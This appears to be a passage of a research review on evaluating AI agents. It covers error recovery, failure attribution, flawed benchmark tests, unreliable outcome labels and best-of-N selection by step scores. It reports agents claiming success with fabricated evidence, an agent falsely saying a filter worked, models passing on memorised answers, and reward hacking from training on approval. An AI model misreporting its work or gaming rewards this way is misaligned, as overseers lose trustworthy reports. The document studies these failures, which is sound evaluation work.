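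| What the agent mostly did after the run was past recovery | Share of failed runs | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could no longer change the result | 28% | 9 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Gave up | 18% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 17 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 8 |

Reviewers normally want an agent to run checks and attempt repairs. Together, these were the main activity in about half of the failed runs, so a reviewer who joined late could easily have been reassured by what the agent was doing.

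### How often agents recover

The agent also made at least one error in 71% of the successful runs (about 433) but recovered. It didn't recover in another 1,184 runs, so roughly 27% of the runs with an error still succeeded.

This isn't the share of errors that agents repaired, because a run can contain several. The simple model gives a rough estimate of that share. About 10% of all runs succeeded without any error, and 34% succeeded overall. If errors occurred independently and each had the same chance of repair, that chance would be:

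1 − ln(0.34) ÷ ln(0.099) ≈ 0.53

By this estimate, agents repaired about half of their errors, fewer than the three in four assumed above. At that repair rate, with a 2% error rate, 50-step runs would succeed about 63% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues think that recovery depends on how an agent responds to warnings. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, while in failed runs they did so before the point of no recovery only 37% of the time. Part of this gap comes from that cutoff, which applied only to failed runs. The point of no recovery often came at the same step as the decisive error or one step later, so those agents had little time to respond.

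### How well the simple model fits

Decisive errors in these runs came earlier than they would if every step carried the same risk. If every run lasted 27 steps, a 34% success rate would imply a constant risk of about 4% per step. Half of the decisive errors would then occur by about step 10, but in these runs half had occurred by step 7. Many runs were much longer than 27 steps, which would make the expected midpoint even later.

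Other collections of runs don't all show the same pattern. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of failed runs that averaged 52 steps, with the decisive error coming around step 16 on average. In a larger set of 2,226 shorter runs, the decisive error came close to the middle. In Fan and colleagues' data, first errors came early on GAIA but later on τ²-Bench.

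If some tasks are much riskier than others, their runs go wrong sooner, and errors pooled across tasks will cluster near the start even if the risk of an error is constant within each task. Early errors therefore don't prove that the risk falls as a run goes on.

There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared agents that used the same model in different scaffolds. Two agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 solved 79.2% and 78.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They had the same outcome on 93% of tasks, compared with about 67% if each had failed at random. All 19 agents in the study failed the same 55 of the 500 tasks. If failures were random, there would almost certainly not be even one task that all 19 failed.

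Such differences in risk between tasks can change the success rate considerably. Suppose an agent never makes a fatal error on half of its tasks and has a 4% risk per step on the other half. The average risk is still 2%, but 56% of 50-step runs succeed instead of 36%. At 100 steps, 51% succeed instead of 13%. When risk is concentrated in certain tasks, the simple model therefore underestimates success on long runs and overestimates the chance that retrying a failed task will work.

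Errors within a run aren't independent either. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues point out that after a mistake, every later step works from a corrupted record, which can lead to failed tool calls, contradictions and repeated attempts at recovery. In the simple model, this doesn't change the outcome if the first error is already fatal. But it matters for repairs, because an agent that has misunderstood a problem may interpret new evidence through the same misunderstanding. Treating repair attempts as independent would then overstate how much a longer run helps.

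### A step that was never taken

An agent can do every step correctly and still fail because it left something out. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the agent has a 95% chance of remembering each one. It will remember all ten only about 60% of the time. If it correctly handles every requirement it remembers, a perfect judge of individual steps would approve every step even in the 40% of runs that fail.

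In 14.9% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error was ignoring or forgetting an explicit requirement. Some of these errors, such as writing a file in the wrong format, would have shown up in a particular step, but others would not have shown up in any.

A case from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues shows how an omission can go unnoticed. A group of agents had to find the price of mailing a DVD to Colombia with three carriers. The coordinating agent told the browser agent to look up DHL's price, but the browser agent clicked on FedEx's price calculator instead and returned an empty form. The coordinating agent then recorded the FedEx lookup as done, and every later step relied on that record. An attentive reviewer could have rejected the click. After that, someone could have discovered the missing price only by comparing the record with what the browser had returned.

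Knowing the requirements makes omissions easier to notice. Zhao and colleagues had the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 2,659 openings from 600 runs, without knowing how the runs ended, and judge whether each run was already past recovery at that point. The model recognised 3% of the unrecoverable cases caused by an ignored requirement when it knew only the task's name, and 22% when it also had the core requirements.

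Across all causes, the requirements raised the share of runs past recovery that the model recognised from 18.2% to 28.8%. Its warnings were fairly reliable, since 82% of the runs it flagged were past recovery. If it wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were still recoverable, roughly the rate the researchers found early in successful runs, the absence of a warning would have a likelihood ratio of 0.712 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.73, and would lower the odds that a run was past recovery by only about a quarter. The model also flagged at most 8.7% of failures before the point of no recovery. People might do better, but the study didn't test them.

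### Sound steps for the wrong plan

A plan can be wrong even if the agent carries it out well. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis of about 10,000 runs in which agents did worse with a poorly specified plan than with no plan. Twelve of the 55 tasks that all 19 agents failed in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study may be the clearest examples of competent work on the wrong plan.

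These twelve tasks looked simple. For each one, the reference solution, which is the fix the project's developers adopted, changed at most ten lines in one file. The benchmark's human annotators had estimated that four of the tasks would take less than 15 minutes and the other eight between 15 minutes and an hour. The fixes averaged 4.75 changed lines, close to the average of 3.76 for 25 similar tasks that every agent solved.

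The researchers compared the best agent's work on each task with the reference solution. The agent found the right file in all twelve cases and edited it in ten. In ten of the twelve cases, the researchers concluded that the agent had misjudged which part of the program should change or how far the change should go. For example, it might change the code that called a faulty function instead of the function itself. In the other two cases, the agent abandoned a correct fix partway through or used the wrong formatting commands.

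One of the ten, matplotlib-23476, concerns a Python library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, the library doubles a chart's resolution internally and keeps the original value in a separate field. But saving a chart stored the doubled value, and loading the chart doubled it again. A resolution of 200 became 400, then 800 after another save and load.

The reference solution adds three lines to the function that prepares a chart for saving, so that it stores the original resolution. The best agent, which took 61 steps, found the file that contains this function and worked out that the resolution was doubling. It then tried to stop the doubling by editing four other files that control how charts appear on screen. But the doubling was intentional, because high-resolution screens need it, and the bug was that the doubled value was being saved.

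A reviewer watching this run would have seen the agent find the relevant file, diagnose the symptom correctly and edit the code that produced it. To object, she would have had to ask whether the doubling itself was wrong, which requires some understanding of how the library is meant to work. Checking that each edit did what the agent intended would not have led her to ask that.

The detailed comparison covered only the best agents' attempts, so the study doesn't show that all 19 agents made the same mistake. The researchers also compared those attempts with a solution they already knew to be correct. Someone who had only the bug report might see changing the display code as a reasonable alternative.

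### Were the tests at fault?

Every agent may have failed some of these tasks because the tests were unfair. A fix can solve the problem in the bug report and still fail a test that accepts only one particular solution. Mehtiyev and Assunção say that the agents' fixes passed the agents' own tests but failed the benchmark's. This could happen either because a fix is superficial or because a test is too narrow.

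At least one of the twelve has this problem. In django-16667, a web form crashes when someone enters a year outside the permitted range. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the tests require the program to return the exact text "0-0-0", which the bug report never mentions. An agent could stop the crash in another sensible way and still fail. Mehtiyev and Assunção count this task among the ten errors of architectural judgment, but failing it is poor evidence of such an error.

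A second task, django-10999, also looks doubtful. According to their summary, the agent applied the fix proposed in the bug report, while the reference solution redesigned the code. A good programmer should have noticed if the proposed fix was inadequate, but if it was adequate, the tests required more than the report described.

None of the twelve tasks is among the examples in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), another audit, which looks for tests that demand unstated details. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) describes three other tasks that all eight agents failed because of faults in the benchmark's software, which shows that every agent can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the agents. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports serious problems in 59.4% of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. If the twelve were typical of that group, about seven of them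 would have such problems.

One of the study's results fits this suspicion. A fix for one of the twelve tasks had to make 2.4 failing tests pass on average, compared with 1.2 for the 25 tasks that every agent solved. This was the strongest difference among the 90 features the researchers compared. Five features differed at the usual 5% threshold, about as many as chance would produce, though this one is less likely to be chance. More tests may mean a harder task, but they also provide more opportunities for an unstated requirement.

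The matplotlib-23476 case doesn't depend on the other eleven, because the way the library works gives a reason to prefer the reference solution. It is unclear how often failures on simple tasks come from wrong plans rather than faulty tests.

### Finding the decisive step afterwards

It is hard to identify the step that caused a run to fail, even for a reader who has the full record and knows that the run failed. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a benchmark called Who&When to measure this. It contains 184 failures by systems in which several agents share a task, for example with one agent browsing the web, another reading files and a third coordinating them. Three experts recorded the agent and step responsible for each failure.

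The benchmark defines an error as decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have made the failed task succeed. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. Taken literally, this definition could select even a harmless first mistake, because all the steps after it would be corrected too. In practice, the experts looked for the most serious mistake, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that judging seriousness can be subjective.

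The work took the experts 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. When an agent had failed to find something online, the experts had to visit the websites themselves to check whether the information was there. Even then, each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases, which the group settled by discussion.

Zhao and colleagues' annotators agreed very closely on timing (a weighted kappa of at least 0.94), so they seem to have found the task easier. However, they started from a draft written by a language model, which may have drawn them towards the same answer. Weighted kappa also gives partial credit for choosing a nearby step.

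Language models do much worse than the experts. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested them on the "hand-crafted" part of Who&When, which contains 58 long runs by Magentic-One, a system its developers designed by hand. When GPT-4o read the whole record at once, it named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%. The web-browsing agent caused more of these failures than any other, so a judge can often name the right agent without knowing what it did wrong.

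| Method, without access to the correct answer | Right step |
|---|---|
| Choosing a step at random | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole record at once | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o, reading one step at a time | 13.8% |
| Choosing the longest step | 19.5% |
| GPT-5, with the best of six methods | 25.3% |
| SOAP, the researchers' own method | 34.5% |

Choosing the longest step scored higher than both GPT-4o judges in the table. The percentages are imprecise because each is an average of three tests with only 29 runs per test. A score of 6.9% is two runs out of 29. Telling GPT-4o the correct answer to the task raised its score to 18.4% when it read one step at a time, but lowered it to 3.4% when it read everything at once.

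SOAP scores each step of a run using a small open model's internal representations, rather than by asking a model for a verdict. The score measures how far the model's representation of the step departs from a pattern found in other failed runs. SOAP then passes part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps that the model drew on when processing it. This is meant to correct for the tendency to blame a conspicuous consequence, such as an error message, instead of its cause.

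The correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short runs in the other part of the benchmark. On the long Magentic-One runs it added only about one percentage point, so confusing causes with their consequences may not be the main difficulty there. To choose its settings, the method also needed some runs with the decisive step already marked.

A judge that misses the exact step may still come close. In Zhang and colleagues' original tests on the Magentic-One runs, when GPT-4o read the whole record at once, its answer was within five steps of the experts' in 43% of cases. That could be close enough to point a person to the right part of a long run. But accuracy on the exact step fell as runs grew longer, and was close to zero for the longest runs (93 to 130 steps) with every method they tried.

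## How reliable are the labels of task success?

Labels of task success are wrong often enough to change how strongly step approval seems to predict success. On one set of web tasks, fixed rules missed almost half of the runs that experts judged successful, and 30% of the runs that a model judge marked as successful had failed. Such errors usually make a real link look weaker, but they can create a false one if they have the same causes as the errors in approval.

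Outcome labels come from four sources, each with its own typical errors.

| Source of the label | How it works | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Software runs the agent's code and checks what it does | A correct solution fails because it differs in some unstated detail, or an incomplete one passes because no test covers the gap |
| Rules on the final state | A program compares the agent's answer, or the state it left behind, with an expected one | A right answer fails because it has an unexpected form |
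| Human reviewers | People examine the result and often the run | Reviewers miss hidden defects or apply different standards |
| Model judges | A language model reads the run and decides | A failed run passes because it looks successful |

### Correct code that fails the tests

Several of the coding studies above take their labels from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created this benchmark in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 tasks and keep 500 that seemed fair. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

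In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required one particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the programmer has to make a diagram-drawing tool read the type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that names the function differently fails before the tests check anything. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One such description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. A further 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

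OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts, which favors tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, so the rate across the whole benchmark is at least 16%. It is probably well below 59%, since o3 reliably solved the other 362 tasks. Failure labels are therefore least reliable on the tasks that agents fail most often, including those that no agent solves.

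OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks the filter missed.

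*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an independent audit of the full set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two figures are higher partly because they also count tasks whose tests are too easy to pass. Without those tasks, the figures fall to about 23% and 25%, near the top of the audit's range.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that passed every sound task would need to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. It might pass them because the tests are too easy, it guesses the unstated detail, or it saw the solution in training.

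### Wrong code that passes the tests

Tests that cover too little cause the opposite error, letting incorrect solutions pass. The two reviews of SWE-bench Pro differed most on this flaw. Low coverage was the problem the five engineers named most often in 9.4% of all tasks, but the AI investigators found it in only 4.1%. It may be harder to notice because nothing visibly fails.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis which found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct solution. These errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. On KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors, weak tests overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task.

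Zhu and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a trustworthy benchmark. Outcome validity means that a positive result shows the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity.

### Passing code that maintainers would not merge

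A fix can also pass the tests but be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes it accepts. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens. METR paid four maintainers to review 296 patches by five models. The patches covered 95 tasks from three SWE-bench Verified projects, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch.

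Judging by the published averages, the maintainers would have merged just under 40% of the passing patches. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have merged only 68% of those. To adjust for this, METR divides the other rates by 68%. After the adjustment, maintainers would still reject roughly half of the passing patches.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject acceptable work by agents as often as acceptable work by people, and that they never accept a bad patch. It also depends heavily on those 47 human patches. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% is about 54% to 80%, so the share of passing patches that are unacceptable could be from about 30% to just over 50%.

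Maintainers rejected some of these patches because they failed to fix the bug or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. A user who only wants the bug fixed might call a run a success if its patch was rejected only for style or conventions. But minor style complaints don't explain the whole gap. METR also counted how many patches were at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The agents' scores by this measure were again roughly half their test scores.

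The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better. The study is therefore better evidence of what a passing test means than of what agents can achieve.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found a valid patch for only one of the 27, which seems to conflict with the high rate of overly strict tests in OpenAI's audit. Different standards may partly explain this. The engineers in OpenAI's audit asked whether the tests could reject working code, while the maintainers asked whether they would merge a particular patch, and they often refused patches that worked. Also, even when a test is flawed, a patch that fails it can still be incorrect. With only 27 tasks, the true share with a valid patch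 could still be close to one in five.

### Rules and model judges on web tasks

Rules that check the final state suit tasks that end in an answer or a changed record. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of such rules and of 12 model judges with those of experts. The experts, six web-agent researchers, reviewed 1,302 runs from five benchmarks. They saw the agent's reasoning, its actions and screenshots of the browser, and could open the websites when the screenshots weren't enough.

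Precision is the share of runs labelled successful that really succeeded, and recall is the share of really successful runs that got that label. The rules had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%, so they missed about 44% of the successful runs. No model judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge labelled successful had failed. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

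Experts judged 119 of 310 runs successful on WebArena, the largest of the benchmarks with general web tasks. These counts are reconstructed from the published percentages.

| Labeller | Labelled successful | Of these, really successful | Labelled failed | Of these, really failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 81 | 64 | 229 | 174 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 151 | 106 | 159 | 146 |

The rules marked 55 of the 119 successes as failures, often because of trivial differences in wording. For example, one agent was asked which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine, and it answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. The rule marked this run as a failure because it accepted only the park's name.

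Zhu and colleagues report the opposite error for WebArena, saying that faulty text matching overstates performance by 5.2%. The two findings are compatible because both errors appear in the reconstructed figures. The rules passed 17 failed runs, which is 5.5% of all runs, but rejected more than three times as many successful runs.

Checking the final state can also give credit for doing nothing. Some tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's policy. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database as it was. An agent that returns empty replies does the same, and Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

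Label errors can reverse a comparison between agents. On WebArena, the Qwen2.5-VL agent had a higher success rate than the GPT-4o agent under the rule-based labels (29.5% against 25.6%), but a lower one under the experts' labels (33.3% against 42.3%). A study that compared each agent's approval rate with its labelled success rate could therefore reach the wrong conclusion even if every approval judgment were correct.

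Lù and colleagues also examined why model judges accept failed runs. Sometimes the judge overlooked part of the request. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box, and the judge passed a run in which the agent never placed the order. In other cases, the judge relied on what the agent had written. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, but wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

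### Model judges and human reviewers on phone tasks

More recent judges make fewer errors, but the direction of their errors depends on the model. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested six ways of judging runs, each with five models, on 931 runs by agents operating Android phones. Nine graduate students had labelled the runs, with two to four reviewing each one. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The most accurate judge was Gemini 3 Flash with a simple method that showed it the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots.

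The researchers then looked for runs that at least four of the five existing judging methods got wrong.

| Model used as judge | Successful runs judged failed | Failed runs judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7 | 71 |

GPT-5-mini often relied too much on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. Qwen often accepted runs that finished only part of the task or ignored a condition, such as that the car park had to be the nearest one. Both models also accepted failed runs because the final screen looked right, without checking the details. Using one model as the judge instead of the other could therefore make the same agent look much better or worse.

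Rules did well on at least some phone tasks. They agreed with the human labels on 94.6% of runs from AndroidWorld, one of the six benchmarks in the study, while the WebArena rules agreed with the experts on only about 77% of runs. AndroidWorld's rules inspect the state of the phone, so harmless differences in wording are less likely to cause a wrong label.

All these error rates treat human labels as the truth, but people also make mistakes. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of the phone runs. In AgentRewardBench, two experts agreed on 89.3% of the runs by one agent on WebArena, the only runs where the researchers measured agreement. If two people are each right with probability p and make mistakes independently, they agree with probability:

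p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 88–89% corresponds to a p of about 0.94, so a single reviewer would mislabel about one run in 17. If reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, they can agree this often while mislabeling more runs. Both groups of annotators discussed their disagreements, but discussion of disagreements can't correct an error that everyone made. In the user experiments described earlier, many people overlooked the same hidden defects.

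### Successes that a careful reviewer would reject

A run can be correctly labeled a success even if a reviewer would be right to reject some of its steps. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, looked for such cases among 1,136 successful runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each run, they combined other successful runs of the same task into a map of known solutions. They then scored the run from 0 to 100, mainly on how much of a known solution it covered and how sensibly it moved between reading, editing and testing. Going backwards or blindly repeating an action lowered the score.

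The researchers call a successful run with a score below 47 a "Lucky Pass". There were 122, or 10.7%.

| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent made repeated, poorly planned attempts until one worked |
| Incomplete solution | 41 | The agent made a partial fix that the tests didn't expose |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The agent made a quick fix and never checked it |
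| Unusual but valid | 15 | The agent took a different route from the known solutions |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent wandered through the code for a very long time |

A reviewer would have no good reason to reject the 15 unusual but valid solutions. The 41 incomplete solutions probably include wrong labels, because a partial fix shouldn't count as a success. In the remaining 66 runs, or 5.8% of the successes, the label may well be right although the agent worked badly.

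Software scored and sorted the runs, and Sahoo and colleagues don't report having people check the Lucky Pass labels. The cutoff of 47 comes from a pilot study, in which a value near 47 on a related score best separated successful from failed runs. A Lucky Pass is therefore a success that resembles a typical failure, and it may not contain a wrong step. The share of successes labeled Lucky Passes ranges from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

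Agents can also pass because they copied or memorized the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models had copied fixes from the projects' history. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" option that the task description didn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the option from a later version of the software. A reviewer could reasonably have objected to the agent adding an option nobody had asked for, yet the run passed.

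Runs that succeed even though the agent worked badly mainly make rejection a weaker sign of failure. Suppose 60% of runs succeed, and a reviewer rejects half of the failed runs and none of the successful ones. A rejected run then has no chance of success, and an approved one has a 75% chance. If she also rejects 10% of the successful runs because the agent worked badly, the chance of success after a rejection rises from zero to 23%, while the chance after an approval falls only from 75% to 73%. This happens even though she judges steps as well as before and all the labels are correct.

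### How random label errors weaken the measured link

When labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to approval, the difference in approval between successful and failed runs looks smaller than it is. How much smaller depends on the labels' positive predictive value (PPV) and negative predictive value (NPV). PPV, also called precision, is the share of runs labelled successful that really succeeded. NPV is the share of runs labelled failed that really failed.

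Let *a₁* be the approval rate among runs that really succeeded and *a₀* the rate among runs that really failed. Runs labelled successful are a mixture of the two, as are runs labelled failed:

approval rate among labelled successes = PPV × a₁ + (1 − PPV) × a₀

approval rate among labelled failures = (1 − NPV) × a₁ + NPV × a₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the measured gap:

measured gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (a₁ − a₀)

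With a PPV of 0.7 and an NPV of 0.9, the factor is 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.6, so the measured gap is 60% of the real one. The reviewer in the invented example at the start approved 90% of successful runs and 70% of failed ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. With these labels, she would seem to approve 84% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, a gap of 12 points. Her rejections would lose even more of their apparent value, because she would seem to reject successful runs 57% as often as failed ones, when she actually rejects them a third as often.

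These values are realistic. On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge had a PPV of 0.70 and an NPV of 0.92, which gives a factor of 0.62. The rules had a PPV of 0.79 and an NPV of 0.76, which gives 0.55. The rules would therefore weaken the measured link slightly more than the judge would, despite their higher PPV, because more of their failure labels are wrong.

The correlation between approval and success shrinks by a related factor, the correlation between the labels and the truth:

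measured correlation = real correlation × correlation between label and truth

In the reconstructed WebArena figures, the correlation between labeled and actual success is about 0.50 when the rules assign the labels and 0.64 when the judge does. A true correlation of 0.40 between approval and success would therefore appear as 0.20 with the rules and 0.25 with the judge. A weak measured correlation can result from inaccurate labels as well as from people misjudging the steps.

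Researchers who know the PPV and NPV can reverse the calculation, dividing the measured gap of 12 points by 0.6 to get the real gap of 20. But both values depend on how often agents succeed, so researchers have to measure them on the mixture of agents and tasks they are studying. Using values from another benchmark could make the corrected gap too large or too small.

### When approval and the label share a mistake

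The correction fails if whatever misleads the reviewer approving the steps also misleads the labeller. Suppose there are 100 successful and 100 failed runs, and 60 of each look polished, with tidy steps and a confident final message. If a reviewer approves all the polished runs and no others, she approves 60% of each group, so her approval does not predict success.

Now suppose a model judge labels the runs. It correctly labels every success and every failure that looks messy, but it labels half of the failures that look polished as successes.

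| | Labelled successful | Labelled failed |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the reviewer | 90 | 30 |
| Rejected by the reviewer | 40 | 40 |
| Share approved | 69% | 43% |

Approval now seems to separate successes from failures by 26 percentage points, although the real difference is zero. Checking the labels' accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because they are fairly good, with a PPV of 0.77 and an NPV of 1. Dividing by the usual factor would increase the error by raising the gap to 34 points.

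There is a serious risk that model judges will make the same mistakes as the person approving steps, because many of them read the same record. The agent's claim about the search filter, which the judge accepted, could also persuade a user. Human reviewers run a similar risk if they see the agent's reasoning before they decide whether the task succeeded. The risk is greater when the same person labels both the steps and the outcome.

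Tests don't use the agent's messages, so a confident tone can't affect their results. But they can miss the same defects that people miss. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed more than half of the defects that the supplied tests missed. Obvious faults tend to cause both a failed test and an objection from the reviewer, while subtle ones may cause neither. Approval would then predict test results better than it predicts whether the software works.

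Researchers could check for shared mistakes by re-examining some of the runs labelled successful, both approved and rejected. Experts would inspect the result, such as the shopping cart or the running program, without seeing the agent's steps or messages. If approval predicts success and the label errors are unrelated to approval, false successes should be rarer among the approved runs. In the invented example, they are instead more common among the approved runs, at 30 of 90, compared with none of the 40 rejected runs.

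## Does selecting or training on step approval produce more successful runs?

Step scores can help pick successful runs, but the best result so far combines them with a verdict on the finished run. Those scores also came from language models rather than people. Training an agent on approval is riskier, because the agent may learn to win approval without succeeding more often. Giving approval in advance can partly prevent this, but the agent then won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't foresee.

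### Why a good predictor can pick bad runs

In best-of-N selection, an agent attempts a task N times and a judge keeps the run it scores highest. This is a harder test than correlation because every run attempts the same task, so giving higher scores to easy tasks doesn't help the judge pick a successful run. And because only the top score counts, a failed run that the judge overrates has a good chance of being kept.

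Suppose 60% of an agent's runs succeed and score 2, 30% fail obviously and score 1, and 10% fail but look impressive and score 3. Although the score correlates with success at about 0.41, the highest-scoring of N independent runs is a success only if at least one run scores 2 and none scores 3, which has a probability of 0.9ᴺ − 0.3ᴺ.

| Number of runs to choose from | Chance that the top-scoring run succeeded |
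|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 19% |

When the judge chooses between two runs, it mostly rejects obvious failures. When it chooses among eight, 57% of the time they include a failed run that looks impressive, and the judge always picks it. With eight runs, a random choice would be more likely to succeed than the judge's.

Training on the same scores can do more damage than selecting on them, because training changes what the agent produces. If failed runs that look impressive earn the highest reward, the agent learns to produce more of them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the agent's designers would not want.

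### Four ways to combine step scores

A judge that scores individual steps needs a rule for combining those scores into one score for the run. The usual rules take the mean, the product, the minimum or the last step's score. In this invented example, each step score is the judge's estimated probability that the step is correct.

| | Step scores | Mean | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
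| Run A | 0.95, 0.30, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Run B | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Ranking by the mean puts run A first, and ranking by the minimum puts run B first. Which ranking is better depends on what happened at A's second step. If the agent made a false assumption there and never checked it, the minimum gives the better ranking. If the agent corrected the assumption at the next step, the minimum penalises run A for a mistake that no longer matters.

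The mean also hides a single bad step in a long run. If run A had 40 steps and only one scored 0.30, its mean would be 0.93. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores instead, and *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) does the same. The product falls with every step scored below 1, so ten steps at 0.95 score less than two steps at 0.80 (0.60 against 0.64). It therefore tends to favour short runs, including those of agents that stop early.

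The last step's score depends heavily on the labelling rule. If the rule marks every step that depends on an uncorrected error as wrong, as in Fan and colleagues' benchmark, the last step's label largely shows whether the run ended in error, which is close to measuring the outcome itself.

There is little evidence on which rule for combining step scores works best for agents. Cheng and colleagues (2025), cited by Fan and colleagues, favour the minimum over the sum for training models to reason. But reasoning differs from agent work, where a later step can often reveal and repair a mistake.

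### Choosing the best of eight runs

Fan and colleagues tested selection on GAIA, with eight runs per task. Five language models each served as judge, labelling the steps and deciding whether the run had succeeded. The researchers compared four ways of using these judgments:

- keep the run with the most approved steps
- keep the run with the largest share of approved steps
- keep the first run that the judge considers successful
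- keep the runs that the judge considers successful, then use the step labels to choose among them

The table shows how often the chosen run was correct.

| Judge | Number of approved steps | Share of approved steps | Outcome verdict | Outcome verdict, then steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 41.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 45.3% | 49.1% | 35.9% | 50.9% |
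| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.7% | 45.3% | 47.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 50.9% | 54.7% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, without thinking | 49.1% | 54.7% | 56.6% | 58.5% |

The most common answer among the eight runs, which can be found without a judge, was correct on 49.1% of tasks. A perfect judge would have chosen a successful run on 77.4% of tasks, because all eight runs failed on the rest.

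The five models that the paper calls "generators" were almost certainly the judges, not the agents that produced the runs. All five share one majority-vote result and one ceiling, which would be very unlikely if each had produced its own runs. A later table also repeats three of the combined results under the heading "Step Evaluator". The paper's claim that step labels often beat outcome verdicts for weaker generators is therefore about weaker judges.

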